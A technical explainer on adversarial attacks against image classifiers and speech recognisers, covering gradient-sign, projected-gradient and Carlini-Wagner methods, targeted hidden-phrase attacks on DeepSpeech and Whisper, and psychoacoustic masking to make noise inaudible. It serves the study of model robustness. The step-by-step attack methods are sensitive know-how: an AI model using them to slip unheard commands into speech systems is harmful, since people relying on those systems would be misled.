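# Adversarial attacks on audio and text models, compared with image attacks

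## How perturbations are built on images, and what sound and text change

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong output, or one the attacker chose, while a person would notice little or nothing wrong. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, but AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Researchers have since applied the idea to speech recognisers, text classifiers and the large language models behind chat assistants.

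Images suit these attacks because a digital image is already a list of numbers, and an attacker can change each one slightly. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a size many networks accept, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. A method designed for pixels needs changes before it works on speech or text, which reach a model in other forms.

### Loss, gradient and distance

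Suppose a classifier labels an image x correctly. The attacker looks for a small change δ, the adversarial perturbation, that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ. Random changes rarely work. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still labeled 51% correctly. Adversarial perturbations about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%.

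To build δ, an attacker needs a loss, a gradient and a measure of how visible the change is. The loss is a single number that measures how close the model's output is to the attacker's goal. An image network computes a score, or logit, for each category, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of one category's probability. The attacker raises the cross-entropy of the correct category to cause any mistake, or lowers the cross-entropy of "ostrich" to make the network answer "ostrich".

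The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each number in the input changes. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, computes it in one backward pass through the network. An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image, the reverse of what happens in training.

Most image work judges how visible a perturbation is by a norm, a measure of the size of δ. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in wide use. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ. A norm bound limits one of these. For example, an L∞ bound of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to 8 steps on its 255-step scale. Carlini and Wagner warn that no norm matches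 human perception perfectly, and they leave the search for a better one to others.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L for the correct label y, keeps only the sign of each entry, multiplies by the bound ε and adds the result to the image:

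x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The attacker changes every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. To aim for a chosen label instead, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step.

A linear score shows how so small a step can matter. Take s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with one weight for each input value. The gradient of s is simply the list of weights, so the attacker moves each xᵢ by ε in the direction of the sign of wᵢ. Each term then grows by ε|wᵢ|, and the whole score grows by ε·m·n, where m is the mean absolute weight. For a 224 by 224 colour image with m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, that comes to

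150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47.2

An average input value contributes about 0.0003 to this total. The score rises from −20, a firm "no", to +27. If the same changes had random signs, most would cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would then be ε·m·√n, or about 0.12, which is 388 times smaller. The shift from the original changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though the bound stays the same.

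Real networks fail in a similar way. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives an error rate of around 63 to 69% for values of ε between 2 and 32 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Making ε sixteen times larger changed the error rate little, probably because the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting image and one large step goes beyond that range.

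Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from the success of a method that needs so little computation that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported significantly more non-linearity along the fast-gradient direction than along random directions, which contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie on one linear piece of the network. However, Carlini and Wagner followed the target category's logit along the straight line between such pairs and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. These findings can both be true, because a path may cross many short linear pieces while the logit along it stays close to a straight line. The linear example explains how tiny changes add up but doesn't settle why trained networks are vulnerable.

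### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy for one long step is many short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent both to attack networks and to train sturdier ones. The attack runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
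3. Wherever a value now lies more than ε from the original, or outside the range of valid pixels, set it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and xₜ for the image after t steps, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))).

A search of this kind could end on a poor local peak of the loss. To see how often that happens, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but for any one image the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which is the argument for testing defences with projected gradient descent.

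Their own defence was adversarial training, which runs the attack on the current images at each training step and then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked versions correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With ε at 8 of the 255 pixel-value steps, its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step fast gradient sign method and 45.8% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Testing with the one-step attack alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

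### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Projected gradient descent fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner fix the outcome, a target category t, and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it. The condition "the classifier outputs t" is either true or false and offers no gradient to follow, so they replace it, as Szegedy and colleagues had done, with a penalty:

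minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of category i. The function f is positive while any other category has a higher logit than the target, and falls to zero when the target's logit equals the highest of the others. If κ is above zero, the optimiser continues until the target leads by κ.

Using logits instead of probabilities in the loss has large effects. The target's probability is almost flat near the original image and steep near the adversarial one. For one loss based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured average gradients of about 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻¹ respectively, so no single weight c works all the way from one image to the other. In their MNIST trials with randomly chosen targets, attacks using the margin between logits succeeded every time, compared with 44% of the time for the same margin between probabilities.

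Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but clipping them can leave the optimiser stuck, so Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for any w, and optimise w instead. If c is too small, δ stays tiny and the attack never reaches the target, while too large a c makes δ bigger than necessary. They therefore use a binary search over 20 values, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each, to find the smallest c that works. Finally, they round every pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store, and where rounding worsens the result, they adjust pixels one at a time.

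This is far slower than a single gradient step, but it defeated defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had cut earlier attacks' success rate (the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal) from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks had a 100% success rate against it.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Carlini and Wagner assumed white-box access to their image networks. They justified this by citing earlier work in which attackers trained a substitute for a black-box model, attacked the substitute, and then used the resulting adversarial examples against the original model.

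A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one output chosen in advance, while any mistake is enough for an untargeted attack. The first formulation by Szegedy and colleagues was targeted, since they searched for the nearest image that the classifier would give a specified label.

An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one the attacker built it on. In the first experiments, Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations made for one digit classifier produced error rates between 2% and 87.1% on others, depending on the pair. A larger κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack makes transfer more likely, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

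A universal perturbation is a single δ that works on many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in 2016. They built up one pattern over a set of photographs until it fooled the network on most of them, and it also worked on photographs outside the set. An attacker can prepare such a pattern once and add it to any later input.

Expectation over transformations accounts for distortion of the input on its way from the attacker to the model. Athalye and colleagues developed it in 2017 for printed pictures and 3D-printed objects, which a camera captures from different angles and in different light. At each step, the attacker applies many random distortions to the input, averages the loss over them and follows the gradient of that average, so that the perturbation still works under most of the distortions.

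### Robust image classification in 2025 and 2026

Defences have improved slowly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. In its late 2020 CIFAR-10 table, with perturbations bounded at 8/255, an ordinarily trained network classified 94.78% of clean images and 0.00% of attacked images correctly, while the best defended network classified 65.87% of attacked images correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 models from the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. Its most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images, compared with 99.5% on clean images for the best undefended model. On ImageNet, where the bound is only half as large (4/255), the 30 defended models average 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under attack.

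The 75.28% figure may be somewhat high. It comes from a network with MeanSparse, an operator added after adversarial training. On RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, a MeanSparse model scores 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. *Auto-ART* (2026) treats a different CIFAR-10 model, at 70.69%, as the state of the art.

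Much of the progress comes from large networks and extra training data. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy for a small network on CIFAR-10 with a fast form of adversarial training. Accuracy also depends heavily on the bound. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), small networks trained with projected gradient descent keep 46.95% at 8/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Under a tight bound on the easiest of these colour-image benchmarks, the best defended classifier still fails on about a quarter of the images.

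### Waveforms and spectrograms

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure measurements, called samples, taken at regular intervals. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 samples a second, so about 9.4 seconds of speech contain as many numbers as the 224 by 224 photograph. An attacker adds δ to the samples, just as they would add it to the pixel values of an image.

Most recognisers first convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency at each moment, and feed that to the network. A typical program cuts the waveform into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, and starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds. A Fourier transform splits each frame into its frequencies. The program then sums the energy in each of a set of frequency bands, often 80, and takes the logarithm of each sum. The bands are narrow at low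 frequencies and wide at high ones, as in human hearing. One second of sound becomes roughly 100 columns of 80 numbers.

The spectrogram grid resembles an image, but an attacker who must deliver an audio file cannot edit it freely, because neighbouring frames share samples and many edited spectrograms correspond to no waveform. The attacker can instead optimise the waveform itself. Fourier transforms, sums and logarithms all have derivatives, so backpropagation can carry the gradient through the spectrogram to the individual audio samples.

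Choosing a loss is less straightforward for speech because a recogniser outputs a sentence, with no fixed rule for matching moments of sound to letters. The attacker therefore needs a loss for whole transcriptions. Limiting the largest change to any sample may also be a poor way to keep a perturbation unnoticed, because it treats all moments alike. A listener may miss a hiss under loud speech but hear the same hiss clearly in a pause.

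### Tokens and embeddings

Text poses a harder problem. A language model first splits a passage into tokens, which are words, word pieces or byte sequences, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. These numbers are only labels, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may be unrelated. The model then replaces each number with an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of real numbers learned in training, and computes with those vectors.

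In a text model, backpropagation goes only as far as the word embeddings. An attacker can calculate which way to push a word's vector, but the pushed vector generally matches no word, as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. Images have a milder form of this problem because pixels must also be rounded to whole levels, but the 256 levels are so close together that rounding only slightly weakens Carlini and Wagner's attack. Word vectors are much further apart, so rounding a small push to the nearest one usually gives back the original word. At best, the gradient helps the attacker estimate which word swaps are worth trying.

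No norm bound can hide a change to text, because a reader can see every altered letter. Replacing one word may also reverse the meaning of a sentence, in which case the model is right to change its answer. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) compares the constraint for images, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, with one for discrete inputs, d(x, x′) < γ. Here d is a distance that must be designed for each field, such as a measure of how far two sentences differ in meaning. Instead of taking gradient steps, the attack tries every permitted substitution of a single symbol, keeps the few results that most favour the wrong answer, and continues from those.

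They tested this on DNA as well as on text, and DNA allows an unusually strict measure of distance between the original and the altered input. Several three-letter groups of DNA code for the same building block of a protein, so swapping one for another leaves the protein unchanged. Using only such swaps, and changing about a tenth of the letters, they cut the accuracy of a network that recognises mouse genes from 94.6% to 8.9%. Ordinary language has no such exact test of sameness, so attacks on text models have to use an approximate one.

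The loss works unchanged on text classifiers because, like image classifiers, they output one score per category. For a language model that writes whole passages, the attacker must first decide which passage, or which opening words, counts as success.

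## Making a speech recogniser transcribe a chosen phrase

To make an image network label a picture "ostrich", an attacker raises that label's score above the others. A speech recogniser has no ready-made score for each sentence it might produce. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) adapted their image attack to this problem and tested it on Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser. For every recording they tried, they found a quiet noise that made the recogniser transcribe a phrase they chose.

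### Why a sentence is harder to target than a category

DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames a second. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next, outputs a probability for each of 28 symbols in every frame. The symbols are the letters a to z, the space, and a "blank" that stands for no new letter. One second of sound allows 28⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁷², sequences of symbols. A separate decoding step then searches for a likely transcription. The attacker needs a loss that accounts for this whole process, but the final transcription provides no gradient, just as an image classifier's final label provides none.

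An earlier team had tried to build the loss from the word error rate, the usual measure of a transcript's quality. It counts the words that a recogniser substituted, dropped or inserted, and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript. The word error rate changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient either. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, multiplied it by a factor that changes smoothly:

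loss = P[ g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ ] · ℓ(ŷ, y)

Here g(x, y) is the network's score for the correct transcript y, ŷ is the transcript it currently outputs, ℓ is the word error rate between the two, and γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. A small change to the sound changes the scores and therefore the probability P, so the attacker can compute a gradient.

This method worked well for causing errors. At the smallest perturbation Cisse and colleagues tested, it produced a word error rate 2.3 times as high as the loss normally used in training did. About 100 listeners could tell the altered recordings from the originals only 53.73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Choosing the output was much harder. When the target sounded similar to the spoken words, the network's output moved towards it without matching it. For example, when the target was "a green thank saint frenzier",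 the output was "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different, the output was wrong but often didn't resemble the target.

### Connectionist temporal classification

Carlini and Wagner used the training loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which is designed for training data that pair a recording with a transcript but don't mark when the speaker says each letter. CTC turns a sequence of symbols, one per frame, into a phrase by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. For example, "a a b blank blank b" becomes "abb". The two b's don't merge because there are blanks between them.

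A sequence that reduces to the phrase p in this way is an alignment of p. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, and the probability of p is the sum over all its alignments:

P(p | x) = Σ over alignments π of p ( ∏ᵢ yⁱ(πᵢ) )

where yⁱ(πᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to symbol πᵢ in frame i. The CTC loss is −log P(p | x).

Suppose a recording has only two frames, and in each the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4. There are four possible sequences:

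| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | "a" | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| a | blank | "a" | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| blank | a | "a" | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| blank | blank | (empty) | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

The phrase "a" has probability 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84, and its CTC loss is −ln 0.84 ≈ 0.17. If the attacker raises the probability of "a" in the first frame to 0.61, the total rises to 0.844. The same change in the second frame has the same effect, so the attacker gets a gradient for both frames without having to decide which one should contain the letter.

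A real recording has too many possible alignments to list, so the program goes through the frames in order and keeps a running total for each position in the phrase. Each total is the combined probability of all partial alignments that have reached that position. The program computes it from a few totals in the previous frame, so the work grows roughly with the number of frames times the length of the phrase.

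Decoding has a similar problem, and recognisers solve it approximately. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each frame and then applies the two rules. Beam search follows several candidates at once and compares the probabilities of whole phrases. The two methods can give different results. If the probabilities in the example are swapped, so that the blank has 0.6 and "a" has 0.4, greedy decoding picks two blanks and returns nothing, although "a" has a total probability of 0.64.

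### Searching for a quiet noise

Carlini and Wagner measured the noise in decibels (dB), relative to the recording:

dB(x) = maxᵢ 20 · log₁₀|xᵢ|, and dBₓ(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

The formula compares the largest sample of the noise with the largest sample of the recording. A result of −20 dB means the noise peaks at a tenth of the recording's peak, and −40 dB means a hundredth. This is the L∞ norm used in image attacks, expressed on a logarithmic scale. The bound here depends on how loud the recording is, while image researchers usually set it relative to the full range of pixel values.

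Ideally, the attacker would minimise dBₓ(δ) directly, on condition that DeepSpeech outputs the target t. As in the image attack, Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a loss. They also had to avoid minimising the peak itself, which tends to make the optimiser oscillate. Only the largest sample has a gradient, and turning it down makes another sample the largest. They minimised the total energy of the noise instead and used the peak as a limit:

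minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The constant c has the same role as in the image attack. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with a bound τ loose enough for a solution to be easy to find.
2. Compute the CTC loss of the target phrase and its gradient with respect to every audio sample.
3. Update δ with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each value, and keep the result within the bound.
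4. When DeepSpeech outputs the target, save δ, lower τ and continue from there. Stop when the search finds no solution under the tighter bound.

In step 2, the gradient has to pass back through the network and then through the preprocessing. DeepSpeech's preprocessing computes the mel-frequency cepstrum, which condenses each column of a spectrogram into a short list of coefficients. Carlini and Wagner treated this computation as another layer of the network. Earlier work on hidden voice commands, which synthesised new sounds instead of altering existing recordings, had found it difficult to pass the gradient through the preprocessing and built its sounds one frame at a time. Carlini and Wagner optimised all the samples together, which suits a recurrent network because a change in one frame can also affect the letters in later frames.

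Carlini and Wagner's search took up to 5,000 steps and about an hour on one graphics card. They reduced this to a few minutes per recording by running ten searches at once. Cisse and colleagues had attributed the difficulty of targeted attacks to speech recognition itself, but Carlini and Wagner succeeded with an ordinary training loss. Their long search may explain the difference, although the two teams attacked different networks and neither tested this directly.

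The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, failed to produce chosen phrases. In one example plotted by Carlini and Wagner, moving in the method's direction lowered the CTC loss quickly at first, but the loss levelled off well before the target phrase appeared. They attributed this to the non-linear preprocessing and the many rounds of the recurrent network, and argued that the linear explanation of adversarial examples doesn't hold for audio. But a single step could still make DeepSpeech mishear a phrase, so part of the contrast with images may come from targeting a chosen sentence, which requires coordinated changes across many frames.

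### A second loss with a fixed alignment

The CTC loss has a drawback for attackers, which is that the optimiser can keep lowering it after the transcription is correct. In the two-frame example, DeepSpeech would already write "a", but the loss is still 0.17, so the optimiser would continue to raise the letter's probability. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a target "ABCD" when the network already outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but the optimiser can also lower the CTC loss by making the "A" more like an "A", which adds noise for no benefit.

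They therefore designed a loss that falls to zero in each frame as soon as the wanted symbol leads. The formula in their paper is

ℓ(y, t) = max( yₜ − maxₜ′≠ₜ yₜ′ , 0 )

where yₜ is the value for the wanted symbol. The sign appears to be reversed. Suppose the wanted "D" has 0.3 and "X" has 0.6. The printed formula gives max(−0.3, 0) = 0, so the optimiser has no reason to change anything. If "D" then rises to 0.6 and "X" falls to 0.3, the loss becomes 0.3, which penalises success. The form that matches their description is

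ℓ(y, t) = max( maxₜ′≠ₜ yₜ′ − yₜ , 0 )

It gives 0.3 in the first case and 0 in the second. It also matches the loss in their image attack, except that it omits the margin κ. Their formula for making the recogniser output silence has the same reversal.

To use this loss, the attacker must know which symbol to aim for in each frame. Trying every alignment would take far too long, so Carlini and Wagner first ran the attack with the CTC loss and read off the most probable symbol in each frame of the result. They fixed that alignment and started a second search from the noise they had already found:

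minimise ‖δ‖² + Σᵢ cᵢ · ℓ(yⁱ, πᵢ), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

Each frame now has its own weight cᵢ, because some characters are harder to produce than others, and a single weight large enough for the hardest would add unnecessary noise to the rest. However, the method controls only the top symbol in each frame. That is enough for greedy decoding, but beam search also counts other alignments, and its transcripts often came close to the target without matching it.

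### Results on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of speech from volunteers, and chose 10 incorrect target phrases at random for each. They counted an attack as successful only if DeepSpeech output the target exactly. With the CTC loss, all the attacks succeeded. The table gives their distortion figures, converted to a share of the recording's peak amplitude.

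| Attack | Mean distortion | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Chosen phrase, second loss (greedy decoding only) | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Chosen phrase from classical music | −20 dB | 10% |

Carlini and Wagner compared −31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. That figure was the mean, and 95% of the distortions lay between −15 dB and −45 dB, or roughly 18% and 0.6% of the peak. A listener would probably notice the noise at the loud end of that range. They published their recordings for readers to judge but reported no listening test.

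DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second, because it writes at most one character per frame. A phrase at that rate has only one possible alignment, with one character in each frame, so the attacker can skip the first search. The five-second music clips, which contained no speech, needed 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, and the peak noise was about three and a half times as large as for speech.

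Silence was the easiest target for Carlini and Wagner, who could make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing from any phrase by adding noise below −45 dB. They used this to partly explain their finding that longer recordings are easier to attack. In a long recording, the attacker can suppress the sounds that don't fit the target, but in a short one, the attacker has to create new letters. Longer target phrases were harder to produce, with each extra character adding about 0.1 dB of distortion.

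These results depend on white-box access and a digital file that goes straight to the recogniser. Carlini and Wagner's attack failed when they played the sound through the air, and even slight random noise added to the file could remove the target phrase. (Later attacks survive playback, including one on a newer recogniser in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026).) The attacker also needs the whole recording in advance, which rules out live speech. Uploaded files are a more plausible target, such as those a platform transcribes to look for banned content.

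### Encoder-decoder recognisers

Many newer recognisers, such as OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, write the transcript one token at a time. Whisper's encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into a series of vectors. Its decoder then chooses each token based on the sound and the tokens already written, until it produces an end token (*Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, 2025). CTC recognisers choose the symbol for each frame independently of the other choices, which limits their use of language context (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, *GhostPrefix*, 2026).

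The attacker's loss actually becomes simpler. The probability of a target sentence is a product with one factor per token:

P(t | x) = ∏ᵢ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, x)

The negative logarithm of the target phrase's probability is a sum of ordinary cross-entropies, with no alignments to add up. But the decoder has learned which words tend to follow each other, which might help it recover the spoken sentence from damaged sound.

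Early comparisons found encoder-decoders somewhat harder to attack, but not necessarily because of what they have learned about language. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) attacked DeepSpeech 2, which uses CTC, and an encoder-decoder built from Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Both transcribed the attacker's phrase almost exactly, with word error rates of 5.1% and 4.0% respectively, but the search on the encoder-decoder began with a norm bound 75 times as large. In a weaker attack that used the same small bound for both, the error rate against the spoken words was 97.5% for DeepSpeech 2 and 22.6% for the encoder-decoder. Much of the encoder-decoder's apparent robustness came from label smoothing, a training technique that discourages overconfident outputs. When it was retrained without label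 smoothing, its error rate rose to 58.6%.

Olivier and Raj (2022) give a closer comparison by keeping the encoder the same. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, they attacked complete encoder-decoders and then their encoders alone, with CTC decoding. They measured the noise by signal-to-noise ratio, 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂), which compares total energy instead of peaks, so their figures aren't on the same scale as Carlini and Wagner's. A higher ratio means quieter noise, and they estimate that people stop noticing it somewhere between 30 and 40 dB. With Transformers, the targeted attack always succeeded, at 37 dB on the full model and 40 dB on the encoder alone. With older recurrent networks, it succeeded on 66% of recordings at 14 dB on the full model, and on 91% at 23 dB on the encoder alone.

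Olivier and Raj suspect that the decoder's extra layers make the gradients less useful to the attacker. *Hear No Evil* (2022) also found CTC significantly more vulnerable than a decoder. When a recogniser combined the two, the attacker could use the CTC scores to outweigh the decoder's.

Olivier and Raj later attacked Whisper. In *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), they report having trouble with the standard Carlini-Wagner attack because the first token was particularly hard to change. They counted that token's loss twice and, as in the original attack, tightened the bound on the perturbation each time Whisper produced the target. The first token may be harder to change because the sound alone has to overcome what the speaker said. For later tokens, the decoder already has the earlier words of the target as context when the attacker computes the loss.

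With this change, the attack worked on Whisper models of every size. On the four English-only models, it succeeded on 76.5% to 100% of recordings, with average signal-to-noise ratios of about 39 to 41 dB. On the five multilingual models, it succeeded on 52.9% to 82.4%, and the noise was louder, with the average ratio falling to 26.6 dB for the largest. These figures are rough because Olivier and Raj used only 17 recordings and one target sentence, so a single recording shifts a success rate by almost six percentage points. They also say they counted only attacks above 30 dB, which conflicts with the average ratios of 29.5 and 26.6 dB for the two largest multilingual models.

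Whisper copes well with ordinary noise, but this gave it little protection against adversarial noise. White noise as strong as the speech raised the largest model's word error rate to 32.6%, while an untargeted perturbation at 35 dB, with about one fifty-sixth of the amplitude, raised it to 45.3%. The multilingual models also have a weak point that DeepSpeech lacked, because they use an ordinary classifier to identify the language before transcribing. Olivier and Raj used noise at only 45 dB to make the medium-sized model choose the wrong language. This pushed its word error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, meaning that it made more errors than there were words.

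Later attacks on encoder-decoder models need less access to the model or less preparation. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports success with all 10 of its target commands on Whisper large-v3, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 23.49 dB. Liu and colleagues use one short sound to replace the transcripts of many different recordings.

The most direct evidence that a decoder's language knowledge might protect it comes from an untargeted attack on live speech, where the attacker has to prepare noise for words the speaker hasn't said yet. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that records one to four seconds of speech, transcribes it and uses a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the next words. A small network then turns the sound and the text into three seconds of noise at 20 dB. The team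 trained the network against Wav2Vec 2.0, a CTC recogniser. In the attack's best setting, the word error rate rose from 2.05% to 35.63%. Averaged over the settings without a delay, it was 27.9%, compared with 15.6% for a version that used only sound.

Accurate prediction may not explain this gain. When Xie and colleagues replaced the predicted words with Wav2Vec's transcript of the coming speech, the error rate in the best setting was only 23.53%. Projected gradient descent with access to the complete recording did worse still, at 17.01%. An attack with the complete recording should be able to do at least as well as one without it, so this baseline was probably far from the strongest possible.

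The noise had almost no effect on Whisper-small. Its word error rate is about 4% on clean recordings and averaged between 4.37% and 4.58% under four versions of the attack, all built on CTC recognisers. Noise built on Wav2Vec raised the error rate of HuBERT, another CTC recogniser, from about 2% to an average of 11.3%. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to override damaged sound. They also point out that Whisper computes a spectrogram, while HuBERT and Wav2Vec learn their features from the raw waveform, and that Whisper's encoder can use the clean speech on both sides of the noise. Their experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't separate their effects.

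It also doesn't show what an attacker with Whisper's gradients could do to live speech. Olivier and Raj used those gradients to attack complete recordings and succeeded in more than half of their attempts on every model, so a model's knowledge of language doesn't stop an attacker who can optimise through the decoder. That knowledge may even help with the later words of a target phrase, because once the decoder has written the start of a familiar sentence, it gives the natural continuation a higher probability.

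## Hiding the noise from listeners and surviving loudspeakers and codecs

Listeners could often hear the noise in Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, and the attack failed when a loudspeaker played the recording. Image attacks address these problems with norm bounds and expectation over transformations, but both methods had to be redesigned for sound. Speech perturbations have to be much larger than image ones, as *Disappeared Command* (2022) points out, so algorithms borrowed from image attacks often hide them poorly.

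### Masking thresholds in place of a norm bound

At each frequency, people cannot hear sounds below a certain level, called the threshold in quiet. A loud tone raises this threshold for sounds close to it in frequency, an effect called frequency masking. In temporal masking, a loud sound hides quieter ones just before or after it. MP3 encoders use these effects to save space by estimating the raised threshold and discarding detail below it. An attacker can use the same estimate to find where added noise will go unheard.

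The masking threshold sets a separate limit on the attacker's noise for every frequency at every moment. The limit is high near the strongest frequencies of a loud vowel and drops to the threshold in quiet during a pause.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took their thresholds from the MP3 model. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of how speech sounds follow one another. For each time t and frequency k, they computed how much room was left for noise:

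Φ(t, k) = H(t, k) − D(t, k) + λ

H is the hearing threshold, D is the level of the noise so far and λ is a tolerance, all in decibels. The attack set negative values to zero, rescaled the rest to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplied the gradient by the result and by a second factor based on H alone. Where the noise had reached the limit set by H and λ, the gradient became zero and the optimiser added no more.

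These limits made the attack harder. Without them, Kaldi's word error rate against the attacker's sentence was 1.43%, but the noise exceeded the hearing thresholds by an average of 11.62 dB. With a tolerance of 20 dB, the excess fell to 7.04 dB and the error rate rose to 64.29%. Schönherr and colleagues reduced the error rate to 36.43% and the excess to 5.49 dB by first working out where in the recording each sound of the target sentence fitted best. They could also keep optimising until the attack worked, though with a limit of 5,000 steps, between 2 and 9 attempts in each set of 100 failed, depending on the tolerance and on whether the recording was speech or music.

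In their first listening test, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings. Word error rates were almost the same, at 12.59% and 12.61%, and nobody made out the hidden sentence. This shows that the command was unintelligible, but listeners might still have noticed the noise. In a second test, 30 people rated sound quality, and 27 of them were included in the analysis. They rated the recordings made with hearing thresholds significantly higher than those made without, but usually still below the original. The altered versions came closest to the original for a clip of birdsong, often scoring above 80 out of 100.

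Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, put the threshold into the loss itself:

minimise ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + α · (1/K) Σₖ max( pδ(k) − θₓ(k), 0 )

The first term is the recogniser's cross-entropy for the target phrase t. In the second, pδ(k) is the noise level in frequency band k, θₓ(k) is the masking threshold of the original recording, and K is the number of bands. If a band's threshold is 40 dB, noise at 46 dB adds 6 to the sum and noise at 35 dB adds nothing.

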